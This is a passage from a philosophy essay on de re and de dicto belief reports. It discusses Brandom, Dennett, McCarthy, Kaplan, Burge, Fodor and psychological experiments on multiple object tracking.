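2. A can report, de dicto, that S claims that F*t*.
3. A accepts that *t* = *t*′.
4. A can report, de re, that S claims of *t*′ that it is F.

Here *t* is "the man who has just testified", *t*′ is "that pathological liar" and F is "trustworthy". Only A's acceptance of the identity separates the de re report from the de dicto one. If new evidence convinces the prosecutor that the witness is honest, he must withdraw his de re report, although the lawyer's beliefs haven't changed. A judge who has not made up her mind about the witness can't yet make the prosecutor's report. But if she knows that the witness is the mayor's brother, she can say that the lawyer believes of the mayor's brother that he is trustworthy, without learning anything more about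 the lawyer.

We can also apply the rule in reverse. Brandom held that behind every de re report there must be a de dicto one. So anyone who says that S believes of *t*′ that it is F is committed to this:

- There is some term *t* such that *t* = *t*′ and S believes that F*t*.

A listener who trusts the report can conclude that S has some way of picking out the object, but can't tell what that way is. So Davy's father learned little about how Davy thinks of his teacher.

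Brandom analysed talk of knowledge in the same way. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief. On his account, when we say that someone knows something, we attribute a commitment to her (the belief), attribute an entitlement to it (the justification) and take on the same commitment ourselves (the truth). If we later decide that the belief is false, we stop saying that she knows, even though she has not changed.

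Quine came to describe de re reports in much the same way. In *Pursuit of Truth* (1990), he compared the person who makes one to an actor who steps out of his part and speaks for himself. But he thought such reports were unfit for serious science, because he took them to imply that the believer knows who or what the object is, and what counts as knowing this varies with the context. Brandom thought they were valuable because they mix two standpoints.

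### Explaining why actions succeed or fail

Someone who doesn't know who invented bifocals can't judge whether Adams is right. Once she learns it was Franklin, she knows whose life to look up. Brandom called de re ascriptions "the fundamental representational locution of natural languages" because we use them to say which things a belief is about, and so what we must examine to find out whether it is true.

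He also used them to explain what people end up doing. Nicole is out hunting and wants to shoot a deer. She believes that the animal in front of her is a deer, so she fires, but the animal is a cow. The de dicto report of her belief explains what she is trying to do, but not why she shoots a cow, which she has no reason to do. To explain that, we have to identify the animal in front of her with a certain cow, an identity Nicole does not accept. We can then say that she believes of the cow that it is a deer.

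If the animal had been a deer, Nicole would have had the same reasons and succeeded. She could not have predicted the bad outcome, but a friend with better eyesight could have, by combining her belief with his own knowledge of the animal. De re reports are therefore well suited to predicting the outcomes of actions, which depend on facts the agent may be wrong about.

### Knell's deflationary reading

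On Brandom's account, the words after "of" express the attributor's opinion about the object. One might then doubt that being about an object is a property of the belief itself. Sebastian Knell (2008) develops this reading of Brandom in *A deflationist theory of intentionality?*, where "intentionality" means a thought's being about something.

Knell starts from theories of truth. Deflationists such as Brandom deny that the word "true" describes some deep property of certain claims. If you say something and I answer, "That's interesting, and it's true," I am agreeing with you, and "it's true" gets its content from your remark much as a pronoun does. Knell argues that Brandom's analysis of belief reports allows a similar view of words such as "of" and "about". On this view, these words do not describe a genuine property of mental states but have a different descriptive function, together with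 what Knell calls a performative and a metadescriptive element. The courtroom example illustrates the performative element, since the prosecutor commits himself to the claim that the witness is a liar by saying "of a pathological liar".

If Knell is right, a brain scientist could learn everything about how the lawyer recognises and remembers the witness without finding a further inner property of being about the witness. De re attributions could then be true and useful without showing how anyone represents anything, because their purpose would not be to describe inner representations.

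Even on this view, an attributor can't simply decide what a belief is about. Brandom argued that a claim about how things are never has the same content as a claim about what people are committed to, because the two are incompatible with different claims. For example, if the witness has never told a lie, he can't be a pathological liar, but everyone in court may still be committed to his being one. So when the prosecutor calls the witness a pathological liar, he is making a claim about him that may be false, and if it is, the prosecutor's de re report is false too.

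### Dennett's notional worlds

Dennett had already rejected the idea of two kinds of belief, for reasons of his own. *Beyond belief* (Dennett, 1982) separated what the organism contributes to a belief from what its surroundings contribute. He described the organism's part using the *notional world*, a kind of fictional world that an outside theorist constructs to capture how things seem to the subject. It contains everything the subject believes in. A small child's notional world has Santa Claus in it, and Ralph's has two men where the real world has only Ortcutt. In principle, a theorist could construct a creature's notional world without knowing where the creature lives, by working out what surroundings it is fitted for.

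We can then describe any belief either by placing it in the subject's notional world or by saying which real things it concerns. The second description is easy when the notional world closely matches the real one, as it usually does for people going about their ordinary business. When the match is poor, there may be no good way to say which real object a notional one corresponds to. We don't need to suppose in either case that some beliefs are of a special de re kind.

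One of Dennett's cases concerns a man named Herb, who thinks that every Iranian in California should be deported. Sam, whom Herb has never met, is an Iranian who lives there. Sam's friends might well warn him by saying that Herb believes of Sam that he should be deported, and Sam would be wise to listen. But Herb's notional world need not contain anyone who corresponds to Sam. Brandom's four-step rule does not apply here either, because Herb's claim has no term that refers to Sam. The friends reach their conclusion by combining Herb's general claim with their own knowledge of where Sam comes from and where he lives. They have learned something important to Sam, but nothing about Herb beyond his view of Iranians in general.

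Dennett conceded that there was "a grain of truth" in Bertrand Russell's idea that a believer stands in a special relation to some of the things in his thoughts. He thought the way to study this relation was to ask how to design a creature with a notional world like ours, without relying on misleading doctrines about "the mythic phenomena of de re and de dicto beliefs". John McCarthy copied this passage into his notes on Dennett's 1987 book, *Dennett's "The intentional stance"* (1988), and took the design suggestion more literally than Dennett had.

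### McCarthy's engineering problem

McCarthy had already responded to a draft of Dennett's paper in *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (1980). He advised Dennett to introduce notional worlds on page 5 rather than page 50, because fifty pages on the failings of other theories would bore more readers than they persuaded. He wanted a formal language, suitable for a robot, that could express what the people in Dennett's puzzles believe. He saw no need to settle first what a proposition is or which notion of belief is right, since a designer could try several and see which were useful.

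McCarthy's favourite puzzle was Dennett's story about Shakey's Pizza Parlor. Tom is sitting in the Shakey's in Costa Mesa when someone drugs his drink and moves him to a very similar Shakey's in Westwood. When he wakes up, he refers to the wrong things in all sorts of ways because he doesn't know he has been moved. He recovers as soon as someone tells him. McCarthy noticed that Tom seems to need only this one new fact and does not have to correct his beliefs one at a time. He concluded that a robot's memory should be organised so that the robot could also recover by revising as few sentences as possible.

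McCarthy sketched two ways of doing this. In 1980 he suggested that the robot assume a name stands for the same thing wherever it occurs, until it has a reason to think otherwise. When the assumption causes trouble, the robot replaces the one name with two. This is non-monotonic reasoning, in which new information can overturn earlier conclusions. In the later notes, he proposed attaching the robot's facts to a context, C₀. As long as C₀ holds, the robot treats the facts as simply true. If it meets a contradiction somewhere new, it keeps as many of its old beliefs as its new experience allows.

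An onlooker who knew about the move could make any number of de re reports about Tom, for example that he believes of a table in Westwood that it is in Costa Mesa. Many of these reports would stop being true at the same moment, when Tom learned where he was. We would not expect this from the list of reports alone. It is easier to understand if we consider Tom's notional world, which contains one restaurant where the real world has two.

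McCarthy also thought that sorting beliefs into de re and de dicto left no room for mixtures. If we say that Tom wants an affair with Bill's wife, we may be speaking de re about Bill but only de dicto about the woman. Perhaps Tom has a grudge against Bill and would want an affair with whoever Bill had married. This is a problem for anyone who thinks there are two kinds of desire, but Brandom's approach handles it easily, because the attributor is responsible for the word "Bill" and Tom for the word "wife".

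McCarthy proposed one change to notional worlds themselves. He suspected that they could have contradictory properties, because they are only partial worlds. For example, someone wondering whether 189 is prime might have a partial world in which it is, although no complete world could be like that because 189 is 7 × 27.

In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers*, McCarthy wrote that intentional concepts are meaningful only in approximate theories, and he did not expect concepts such as belief to apply in every imaginable case. He later illustrated this with a D flip-flop, a component that stores one bit in a computer. The manufacturer specifies how it will behave only if the user follows certain rules, such as letting the input voltages settle before the clock signal arrives. If the user breaks them, the manufacturer guarantees nothing, not even that two flip-flops will behave the same way.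 McCarthy thought that predictions from beliefs likewise work only when the system starts in a proper state and receives proper inputs. Secretly moving a man between two matching restaurants breaks the "design rules" for saying what his words refer to.

### Why some reports predict better than others

Ralph's case showed that some true de re reports about an object are better than others for predicting what someone will do to it. This might seem hard to explain if a de re report differs from a de dicto one only in what the attributor accepts. Suppose that the cow Nicole shot was her own, and that she knew her cow was not a deer. Then she, like Ralph, had opposite beliefs about one thing. Why should we expect her to act on one of these beliefs rather than the other? Quine called such pairs "near contraries", and several philosophers have concluded from them that de re reports can't explain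 or predict action. Brandom mentioned such pairs but did not discuss this problem.

A defender of Brandom can reply that, as with Ralph, the two reports do not combine into a report of one contradictory belief, so we can use one without the other. We choose between them by asking how she formed each belief. She formed one on seeing a brown shape among the trees, and the other over years of looking after her cow. When she fired, the animal appeared to her as the brown shape, so the report that she believed it to be a deer is the one that explains the shot.

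Ernest Sosa and Mark Pastin (1981) distinguished between two kinds of property. A *motivating* property of an object makes the agent want to act on it, and a *locating* property lets her find it at the time. Imagine that Nicole had lost sight of the animal before she could fire, and that the cow had reached home before she did. She might have patted it in the yard while telling her family about the deer she meant to go back for. She was motivated by its being the animal in the wood, but she located the cow in the yard by its familiar look. Similarly, Ralph could sit on the beach telling Ortcutt of his plans for the man in the brown hat, without realising that Ortcutt was that man. For an agent to act on an object, the same property must both motivate her and locate the object, or she must realise that the two properties belong to one thing.

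This reply would be circular if our only reason for treating the wood and the yard as different contexts were that Nicole behaves differently in them. We can avoid this by asking whether she has kept track of the animal. A new context begins when she loses track of it, meaning that it moves or changes appearance without her seeing or otherwise knowing. If she had followed the animal all the way home, she would have discovered her mistake.

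The reply preserves Brandom's explanation of why Nicole shot the cow. But whether she lost track of the animal, and which of its properties motivated her, are facts about Nicole. An attributor must already know some of these facts, which neither report contains, to pick the right one of two true de re reports. So Brandom can be right about how the two kinds of report differ, but how well they predict behaviour still depends on how things appear to the subject.

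Brandom recognises cases that his rule does not cover. The *Week 10 Handout* distinguishes ordinary de re reports from "epistemically strong" de re beliefs, such as those we express with the word "I". The philosopher John Perry once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was that shopper. All along he had believed, of a man who was Perry himself, that this man was making a mess. He stopped and saw to his own bag only when he thought "I am making a mess". The same de re report was true before and after he realised this, so it can't explain why he stopped. Brandom agrees that "I" plays a unique part in knowledge and motivation, and treats it separately.

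### Systems that take no part in giving reasons

Brandom's rule begins with someone making a claim. Mice and thermostats make no claims and accept no identities, so it is unclear what a de dicto report about either of them would be faithful to.

In *A Social Route from Reasoning to Representing*, Brandom distinguishes *sapience*, or understanding, from *sentience*, the capacity to be awake and aware, which we share with cats. He distinguishes both from the ability to respond reliably to some things and not to others, which thermostats and land mines also have. We treat something as sapient when we explain its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it as its reasons. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but Brandom asks where the person who takes the stance gets her own beliefs. If she has them only because somebody else interprets her, that interpreter needs an interpreter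 too, and so on without end.

In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom ended this regress with a community whose members interpret one another. They give their claims content by holding each other to their commitments and asking each other for reasons, without help from anyone outside. He called this *original* intentionality. An animal or machine that takes no part in the practice has only *derivative* intentionality, meaning that its states are about things only because members of such a community treat it as having reasons. Dennett would not accept this division, because he thought that people's own intentionality derives from natural selection.

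When we say that the mouse believes of the cat that it is on the left, we choose the word "cat" as we would in any de re report. But we also treat the mouse as having a commitment it could not acknowledge. This makes sense of Quine's remark that we may use whatever English sentence we find convenient to describe what a mouse fears.

Mice avoided cats long before anyone interpreted their behaviour, though, and treating a lectern as having reasons does not change how it behaves. Brandom can say that our predictions about the mouse succeed because it responds reliably to cats, and that this requires no intentionality of either kind. But then derivative intentionality does not explain the mouse's behaviour. How the mouse tells cats from other things explains it, and a de re attribution leaves that out.

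McCarthy's comments on another of Dennett's examples, a frog that snaps at a lead pellet, show how much freedom an attributor has with such animals. We could say that the frog has mistaken the pellet for a fly, or we could call frogs eaters of dark objects. McCarthy wrote that "you can have it however you like", but that calling the frog a dark-object eater explains less of what it does than crediting it with a desire to satisfy its hunger. He thought the frog's anatomy might settle the narrower question of what its retina detects. If the brain rejects some of the dark spots that the retina passes on, the retina is best described as a detector of dark objects, and the brain distinguishes food from pellets.

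## The view that de re belief is a special link between a mind and an object

Brandom denied that de re reports pick out a special kind of belief. According to Loeffler (2013), in *Belief ascriptions and social externalism*, most philosophers now think that they do, and that beliefs of this kind stand in an especially close relation to their objects. If so, a true de re report implies something about the believer, because it implies that this relation holds. The main argument for such a relation comes from a problem about exportation, the step from a de dicto report to a de re one.

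### The shortest spy

Most people believe that there are spies, but few suspect anyone in particular. Quine wanted to keep these two reports apart:

- Ralph believes that there are spies.
- There is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

The second would interest the FBI and the first would not. But David Kaplan (1968) showed in *Quantifying In* that, if exportation is always valid, we can get from the first to the second with very little help:

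1. Ralph believes that there are spies and that no two of them are the same height. So he believes that one of them is the shortest.
2. Ralph therefore believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
3. Suppose there really is exactly one shortest spy. By exportation, Ralph believes of that person that he is a spy.
4. So there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

The argument does not depend on height. No two people are born at exactly the same place and time, so we could rank all spies by where and when they were born and talk about the first one on the list. An argument of this kind later persuaded Quine to give up exportation.

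Kaplan hoped to define de re belief in terms of de dicto belief and some relation between the believer's words and the object. He counted descriptions such as "the man in the brown hat" as names, and his first attempt was this:

- Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy if and only if some name α denotes Ortcutt and Ralph believes "α is a spy".

The definition fits Quine's verdicts on Ralph, since Ralph need not have a single name under which he believes Ortcutt both to be a spy and not to be one. But it also makes exportation valid, even for "the shortest spy", because that description denotes the shortest spy. Kaplan's diagnosis was that Ralph plays no significant part in the relation of denoting. English speakers all have roughly the same stock of names and descriptions, so the definition would link them all to the same people.

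### Kaplan's three conditions

Kaplan had met a similar problem with statements about what is necessarily true of a number. He solved it by allowing only names like "9", which denotes the same number whatever the world is like, and excluding names like "the number of planets". People have no names like "9", so he looked for another close connection between a name and a person.

Kaplan arrived at this link by thinking about pictures. What a picture is *of* depends on how it came about, so it can be of one person and resemble another. One photograph of Kaplan looked like the entertainer Steve Allen, but it was of Kaplan because he was the one in front of the camera. If witnesses describe a criminal to a police artist, the drawing is of the criminal even if it looks nothing like him. If the artist instead draws Santa Claus from a careful reading of a poem, the drawing is of nobody, even if people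 dressed as Santa look just like it.

Names work similarly. A name's denotation depends on its descriptive content, but whom it is a name *of*, for a particular user, depends on how that user acquired it. Ralph and Fred may both use the name "John Smith" but have got it from different men. Kaplan added that some names are more *vivid* than others. A vivid name is a rich collection of images, names and partial descriptions that someone uses to think of a person. The user need not always be able to recognise that person, or to find them. For example, a historian may have a more vivid name for Julius Caesar than for her neighbour.

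In Kaplan's final definition, Ralph believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy if and only if Ralph believes "α is a spy" for some name α that meets three conditions:

- α denotes Ortcutt.
- α is a name of Ortcutt for Ralph, which requires Ortcutt to have played a significant part in how Ralph came by it.
- α is sufficiently vivid.

The table applies the conditions to several names. "Newman 1" is Kaplan's name for the first child to be born in the twenty-second century, and Holmes is a detective who has just found a murder victim.

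| Name and user | Denotes someone? | Comes from that person? | Vivid? | De re belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The shortest spy", for Ralph | yes | no | no | no |
| "Newman 1", for Kaplan | yes, if the child is born | no | no | no |
| "The murderer", for Holmes at the start | yes | yes, by way of the victim | no | no |
| "The murderer", for Holmes once he has built up his case | yes | yes | yes | yes |

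The Holmes case is the reason for the third condition. The murderer caused the scene that Holmes is looking at, so without this condition Holmes would count as believing of a particular person that he was the murderer as soon as he saw the body. Kaplan thought that we should say this only when an arrest is near.

Our most vivid names usually contain mistakes, and may mix up two people. Suppose Ralph has read about Ortcutt in the newspaper, and Fred then deceives him by introducing a man called Wyman as Ortcutt. Ralph's name "Ortcutt" now comes partly from each man. Kaplan looked for the largest part of the name that comes from a single person and is accurate about him, and asked whether that part is still vivid. Ralph's name may contain two such parts, in which case he believes of two people that they are one.

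These conditions rule out some reports that people find useful. The commanding officer who wants the shortest member of the platoon to go first does not want this of Smith, because he did not get the description "the shortest member of the platoon" from Smith. Nor does Herb believe of Sam, whom he has never met, that Sam should be deported. But the remaining reports are more informative. If Davy believes of Mrs. Sanchez that she is too strict, then she has had some effect on him, and he has a fairly full conception of her.

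### Burge on belief that concepts do not complete

Kaplan still treated de re belief as belief in a complete sentence, with further conditions on one of its terms. Tyler Burge disagreed in "Belief De Re" (1977). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he held that a de re belief is not completely conceptualised. The description "the shortest spy in all the world in 2019" picks someone out by concepts alone. But when someone looks at a ball and thinks "that red sphere", the concepts of red and sphere do not determine which sphere the thought is about, since many spheres are red. Which sphere it is about depends on which one the thinker is looking at.

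Burge (1982) restated the idea in *Other Bodies*. On his account, we cannot describe a de re attitude without saying that the person stands in a "not-purely-conceptual, contextual relation" to an object. Such a belief has an incomplete content, like the open sentence "*x* is wholesome", which the believer applies to something in his surroundings. This resembles the three-place form that Quine offered for writing belief reports, but Burge was also describing the belief itself.

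Burge also treated de re belief as more basic than de dicto belief. He argued that anyone who has de dicto beliefs must also have de re beliefs, but that a creature could have de re beliefs without any de dicto ones. Roughly, someone who could describe things but never apply a description to anything he encountered could not connect his concepts with the world. If Burge was right, de re belief can't be de dicto belief with something added, and so can't be reduced to it as many philosophers at the time hoped.

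### Mental files

Kaplan's conditions and Burge's contextual relation do not describe what goes on in a believer's head. One proposal is that people keep *mental files*, each a store of information that they treat as being about one thing. Ralph opens a file when he first glimpses the man in the brown hat, and adds to it whenever he seems to see that man again. He has a separate file for the man at the beach. If he discovers that they are the same man, he can merge the files, and must then decide whether to delete "spy" or "pillar of the community".

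On this proposal, a file is about Ortcutt because the information in it comes from him. It can be about him even if most of that information is false. Kaplan's vivid names are much like files, and Ralph's muddled name "Ortcutt" is like a file in which he has put information about two men.

Psychologists use a related idea, the *object file*, to explain perception. In *Object Files, Properties, and Perceptual Content*, Echeverri (2016) describes object files as mental representations that let perceptual systems track an object as the same one. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn and the philosopher John Campbell have argued that an object's properties can help determine what such a representation refers to, even though the representation does not refer to whatever has those properties. For example, my visual system may use a bird's position to lock on to it. If the bird then flies away and another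 takes its place, the representation can still refer to the first bird.

### Keeping track of identical objects

Pylyshyn's work also led to an experiment on whether people can keep several objects in mind when they can't tell them apart by description. Pylyshyn and Storm (1988), in *Tracking multiple independent targets*, showed seven students ten identical white crosses on a screen. One to five crosses flashed for ten seconds to mark them as targets. Then all ten moved unpredictably for 7 to 15 seconds. The students had to keep their eyes on a square in the centre, and an eye tracker ended the trial if they looked away. At some point a white square briefly replaced one of the crosses, and the students had to press a key only if that cross was a target.

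The targets looked the same as the other crosses at that moment and had moved from their starting positions, so a student could answer reliably only by following them from the beginning. Students responded correctly to 97.9% of target flashes when tracking one target and 85.6% when tracking five, though they were slower with five.

They might have done this by paying attention to one target at a time. They would note each target's position, return to each position in turn, and assume that the nearest cross was the target they had seen there. Pylyshyn and Storm designed a second experiment to make this method fail. Eleven graduate students followed four targets among four other crosses, which moved at about eight degrees of visual angle per second. Every target always had another cross within 1.5 degrees, and the shortest path through all four targets averaged 34 degrees.

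The fastest estimate of the speed of attention in earlier research was 4 milliseconds per degree. At that speed, covering 34 degrees takes 136 milliseconds, during which a cross moves about 1.1 degrees. At a more typical 20 milliseconds per degree, the cross moves more than five degrees, and the nearest cross to its old position will often be the wrong one. The students had three keys for reporting whether a flash was on a target, on another cross or on neither.

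| Method of tracking | Correct responses to target flashes |
|---|---|
| The students | 87.1% |
| Attention visits one target at a time, at 20 milliseconds per degree | 39.8% |
| Attention jumps instantly but spends 100 milliseconds on each target | 30.6% |
| Tracking three targets and guessing about the fourth | 78.6% |

Pylyshyn and Storm explained the result by supposing that vision has a small number of internal pointers, called FINSTs, short for "fingers of instantiation". Each pointer attaches to an object and stays attached as the object moves. Like a pointer in a computer program, it gives access to information about the object but does not contain any. On this hypothesis the students followed all the targets at once, but may have checked them one by one to find out which had flashed, which would explain why they took longer when there were more targets.

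The experiment supports Burge more than Kaplan. The students could surely believe of a particular cross that it was a target, but they had no vivid name for it because it looked exactly like the others. However, Kaplan allowed that other conditions might define other kinds of de re belief, and perhaps a perceptual belief requires less vividness than a belief about someone who is absent.

The evidence for pointers is weaker than the evidence that people can follow several objects. In *How many objects can you track?* (Alvarez and Franconeri, 2007), people followed up to eight objects with 94% accuracy when they moved slowly enough. This is hard to explain with a fixed set of four or five pointers. Alvarez and Franconeri proposed that people instead divide a limited resource among the targets, and so follow each one less precisely as the number grows.

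People also lose track of which target is which. Pylyshyn later gave each target a label at the start and asked for the labels at the end. After ten seconds, people could pick out about 70% of the targets but correctly label only 30%. If each target had kept its own pointer, people should have been able to look up its label. Ayare and Srivastava (2024), in *Multiple Object Tracking Without Pre-attentive Indexing*, repeated the task with 13 people, 14 moving circles and one to eight targets. Labelling was about as good as tracking for up to three targets, but worse for four or more.

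Ayare and Srivastava built a model that tracks objects without pointers. It has one map of where the objects are and another of where the viewer is attending. When an object moves away from an attended place, the model shifts attention to a nearby place that contains an object. The model separately stores which label goes with which place, and this record can fall out of date while the set of targets remains correct. The model reproduces the difference between tracking and labelling. Ayare and Srivastava also questioned the assumptions behind the one-at-a-time method that Pylyshyn and Storm had rejected, because later experiments suggest that attention jumps between places and can work faster than Pylyshyn and Storm had supposed.

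### The defence of unrestricted exportation

Some philosophers accept the conclusion of the argument about the shortest spy. Roderick Chisholm named their view *latitudinarianism* in *Knowledge and Belief* (1976). According to latitudinarians, if Jones believes the proposition that the tallest man is wise, and there is a tallest man, then Jones thereby believes of that man that he is wise. They hold that de re belief is just de dicto belief in a proposition that happens to single out a real object. *About Belief De Re* (1977) defends a definition of this general type, on which believing something of an object consists in believing a suitable proposition.

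Latitudinarians can explain why the FBI would not be interested in Ralph. If we tell an agent that there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy, the agent will expect Ralph to be able to help find that person. Our statement may be true even though it misleads the agent, as when someone who has eaten all the biscuits admits to eating some. Latitudinarians can also accept as true the useful things the captain says about Smith and Sam's friends say about Herb.

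They can add that the proposed restrictions depend on what the person asking wants to know. The logician Jaakko Hintikka allowed exportation only if the believer has an opinion about who the person is. But whether Holmes knows who the murderer is may depend on whether we want a name, a face or an address. Kaplan admitted that vividness, too, depends partly on our interests. This suggests that these conditions reflect the interests of the people discussing the belief and do not mark out a kind of belief. But the objection does not affect Kaplan's causal condition, because whether Ortcutt played a part in how Ralph acquired a name does not depend on anyone's interests.

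Crawford defends Quine by distinguishing being related to an object from knowing which object it is. Suppose Ralph is in an underground car park he has never visited, looking for what he rightly believes is the only exit. He is looking for a particular exit, even though he doesn't know where it is. So even if Ralph can't say who the shortest spy is, his belief may still be about a particular person.

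Latitudinarians still need a way to distinguish Ralph's belief about the shortest spy from his belief about Ortcutt. Imagine that the shortest spy is Ralph's neighbour, whom he has never suspected of anything. On their view, Ralph believes of his neighbour that he is a spy. But Ralph will treat his neighbour as he always has unless he learns that the man is the shortest spy. He can already act on his suspicion of Ortcutt whenever he sees the brown hat. We can call both reports true, but only the one about Ortcutt leads us to expect Ralph to act on his belief towards the man it mentions.

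Perception is a further difficulty for latitudinarians. To treat "that cross is a target" as de dicto, they need a description that picks out the cross. "The cross that flashed at the start" fails if several crosses flashed, and even with one target, the student can't use it to work out which cross to watch now. In a later paper, Crawford discusses another proposal, that such a thought means something like "the object there causing this visual experience". But "there" and "this" depend on the thinker's situation just as "that cross" does, so the description does not turn Burge's contextual relation into a purely conceptual one.

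### What the link leaves open

If de re belief is a special link between a mind and an object, a true de re report identifies the object the believer is linked to. It gives much less information about the believer's inner state, because the object and the inner state can each vary while the other stays the same.

In *Other Bodies*, Burge gave an example much like Dennett's vending machine. Alfred correctly believes an apple to be wholesome. If a rotten apple that looked the same had been there instead, everything inside Alfred could have been the same, but his belief would have been about that apple, and false. Burge concluded that the content of the belief and Alfred's mental state are the same in both cases, and that Alfred applies that content to different things. He also argued that, for concepts such as water, the surroundings help to determine the content as well. Someone who knew only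 which apple Alfred's belief was about would not know how he saw it.

Kaplan pointed out that someone could have one vivid name for Bertrand Russell as a logician and another for him as a social critic, and be unable to work out from what he already knows that the logician and the critic are the same man. Both names are vivid, come from Russell and denote him, so both meet all three conditions. A report that this person believes something of Russell therefore does not specify which name he is using.

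The causal condition is also compatible with almost any inner state. Kaplan imagined people copying a photograph of Julius Caesar repeatedly over the centuries, until the copies no longer looked like him. They would still be pictures of Caesar. Similarly, a file, a pointer or a marked place on a map could each connect a person to a moving cross, and the report that he believes the cross to be a target would be true in every case.

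Philosophers and psychologists who agree that perception links us to particular objects still disagree about what the inner state must contain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge held in later work on perception that we always perceive an object as having some property, and that we perceive it only if it has at least one of the properties we attribute to it. Pylyshyn's pointers, by contrast, attach to objects without attributing any properties to them.

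## The view that explanation needs the system's own way of representing things

A de re report can be true of a believer whatever form his inner state takes, so it is hard to see how the report could explain what he does. Jerry Fodor thought it usually can't. In *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1980), he argued that explaining behaviour by its mental causes requires describing the subject's beliefs and desires in terms of how he represents things.

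Fodor borrowed the phrase "methodological solipsism" from the philosopher Hilary Putnam for the rule that psychologists should describe mental states without relying on whether anything in the world matches them. He did not believe solipsism itself, the doctrine that nothing exists outside one's own mind. Haugeland (1981) reprinted Fodor's paper on this rule in *Mind Design*, alongside Dennett's *Intentional Systems*. Fodor thought that explaining a system's behaviour requires a picture of what goes on inside it, while Dennett needed no such picture to predict behaviour.

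### From form to de dicto reports

Fodor assumed that thinking is a kind of computation. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. To believe or want something is to stand in some relation to an internal representation. Believing that Marvin is melancholy and hoping that he is involve the same representation but different relations to it.
2. Mental processes are computations. They operate on representations according to their form, much as a program that sorts names into alphabetical order uses only the letters.
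3. The form of a representation does not include its reference. "The Morning Star" and "the Evening Star" both refer to Venus, but nobody could discover this from the words alone.
4. So two representations of one object can have different effects on behaviour, provided that they differ in form.
5. A de re report specifies the object and leaves out the form. It therefore puts states with different effects under one description.
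6. To explain behaviour by its mental causes, we need descriptions that keep such states apart. De dicto reports do this.

Fodor called the requirement in the second step the *formality condition*, and admitted that he could not say exactly what "form" means. He also argued in the opposite direction, that good explanations of behaviour use de dicto reports and that this is evidence that mental processes respect the condition. Someone who doubts that thinking is computation therefore still has to deal with his examples.

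Fodor had a further reason for thinking that mental processes can't respond directly to the facts. The instructions "throw the milk away if it is sour" and "throw the milk away if you believe it is sour" can require different actions. If the milk is fresh but you believe it is sour, you obey the first by keeping it and the second by throwing it away. Yet you would try to follow both in exactly the same way, by doing your best to find out whether the milk is sour and then acting on your conclusion. Since you can only act on your conclusion, an instruction to act on the facts whatever you believe would be little help.

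Ordinary de dicto reports do not group beliefs quite as the argument requires. Suppose Sam and Misha each believe themselves to be ill. We would normally say they believe different things, since Sam may be right and Misha wrong. But the words "I'm ill" run through both their heads, and both go to bed. To explain why they do the same thing, we have to count them as in the same state. Conversely, when Sam and his doctor both believe that Sam is ill, we say they believe the same thing, but only Sam goes to bed. Fodor decided to group beliefs by what runs through the believer's head. He therefore needed the inner representation itself for explanation, and a de dicto report in English is only a good guide to it.

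In *States' rights*, Block and Bromberger (1980), two of Fodor's colleagues at MIT, questioned his claim that different contents need different forms. They supposed that the language of thought contains the form "bank", as English does. A system might apply one set of procedures to it during conversations about cheques and another during conversations about fishing. The same form would then have two contents and two sets of effects, depending on the system's state. Fodor could say that these are two forms, "bank₁" and "bank₂". But if every difference in effects counts as a difference in form, Block and Bromberger replied, his claim becomes nearly trivial.

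Fodor accepted the subscripts and called the trick "boring". He said that scientists always count theoretical entities however their theories require, and that psychologists may do the same with representations. This is a fair defence of the argument, but it creates a problem for anyone trying to find out how a system represents an object. We can't first identify the representations by their shape and then see what they do, because we need to know what they do to tell them apart.

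### The girl next door and the missing blocks

Suppose we know that John wants to meet the girl who lives next door. If the report is de dicto, we can expect him to say so when asked, and to call on his neighbour. If it is de re, we know only that the girl next door is someone John wants to meet. He may believe she is in Latvia, in which case he won't say that he wants to meet the girl next door and has no reason to ring her bell.

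Oedipus is another example. It is true of his mother that he wanted to marry her. This desire led him to court her while he thought of her as Jocasta, but he would have acted differently if he had thought of her as his mother.

Fodor said that we can predict "little or nothing" about John from the de re report. People use such reports successfully all the time, but they do so by adding a guess about how the person thinks of the object. If we have seen John chatting with the girl on the stairs, for example, we will assume that he knows where she lives and expect him to knock. We make such guesses so easily that we don't notice how much our predictions depend on them.

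In John's case, a de re report is true but nearly useless for prediction. Fodor also described a case in which de dicto reports are useful and there is nothing for a de re report to be about. In 1971 the computer scientist Terry Winograd presented a program that conversed in English about a small world of geometric blocks that did not exist. It could "arrange" the blocks on request, report where they were, recall where they had been, and plan how to reach a new arrangement. Winograd had set up the machine's memory to hold whatever data it would have held if there had been blocks to see and move.

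We might explain one of the program's moves by saying that it believed one block was on top of another and wanted to get at the lower one. But there was no actual block that the program believed this about. Treating the beliefs as being about entries in the machine's memory would make nonsense of the plans we wanted to explain, because those entries are not stacked on top of one another. If we attribute beliefs to the program at all, they are false beliefs about a world that doesn't exist. Fodor called the program "a mere computer which dreams that it's a robot". The falsity of its beliefs made no difference to what it did next.

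The example shows that a system can behave in an orderly way without being related to the objects it seems to deal with, but such relations may still help explain the behaviour of systems that have them. If someone had connected the program to a camera and a mechanical arm, we might also have wanted to know why the arm closed on a block and not on empty air.

### What relations to the surroundings explain

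Fodor accepted that people think about real things. He was sure that he could think about the baseball pitcher Robin Roberts, and that some causal relation between them made this possible, but he doubted that anyone could make a science of such relations.

Putnam imagined a planet just like ours, except that the liquid that looks like water there has a different chemical composition, XYZ. Each of us has an exact double there. When you think "water is wet", your thought is about H₂O, while your double's thought is about XYZ. Fodor argued from this that to state a law linking thoughts to their objects, psychologists would need a scientific description of every object people think about. Chemists can supply one for salt, where a description such as "what Granny likes with her herring" would not do, but nobody has one for pencils. Fodor concluded that psychologists would have to wait until all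 the other sciences were finished before they could state such laws.

This is a higher standard than other scientists meet. Baker (1994), in *Content and Context*, pointed out that two lumps of rock could be identical down to their smallest particles even if only one was a planet, because a planet must orbit a star. Fodor agreed that astronomers may use the property of being a planet in explanations, but by then he had developed new tests to show why the relations that give thoughts their objects should be treated differently. Baker argued that every version of these tests either admits those relations or excludes being a planet too.

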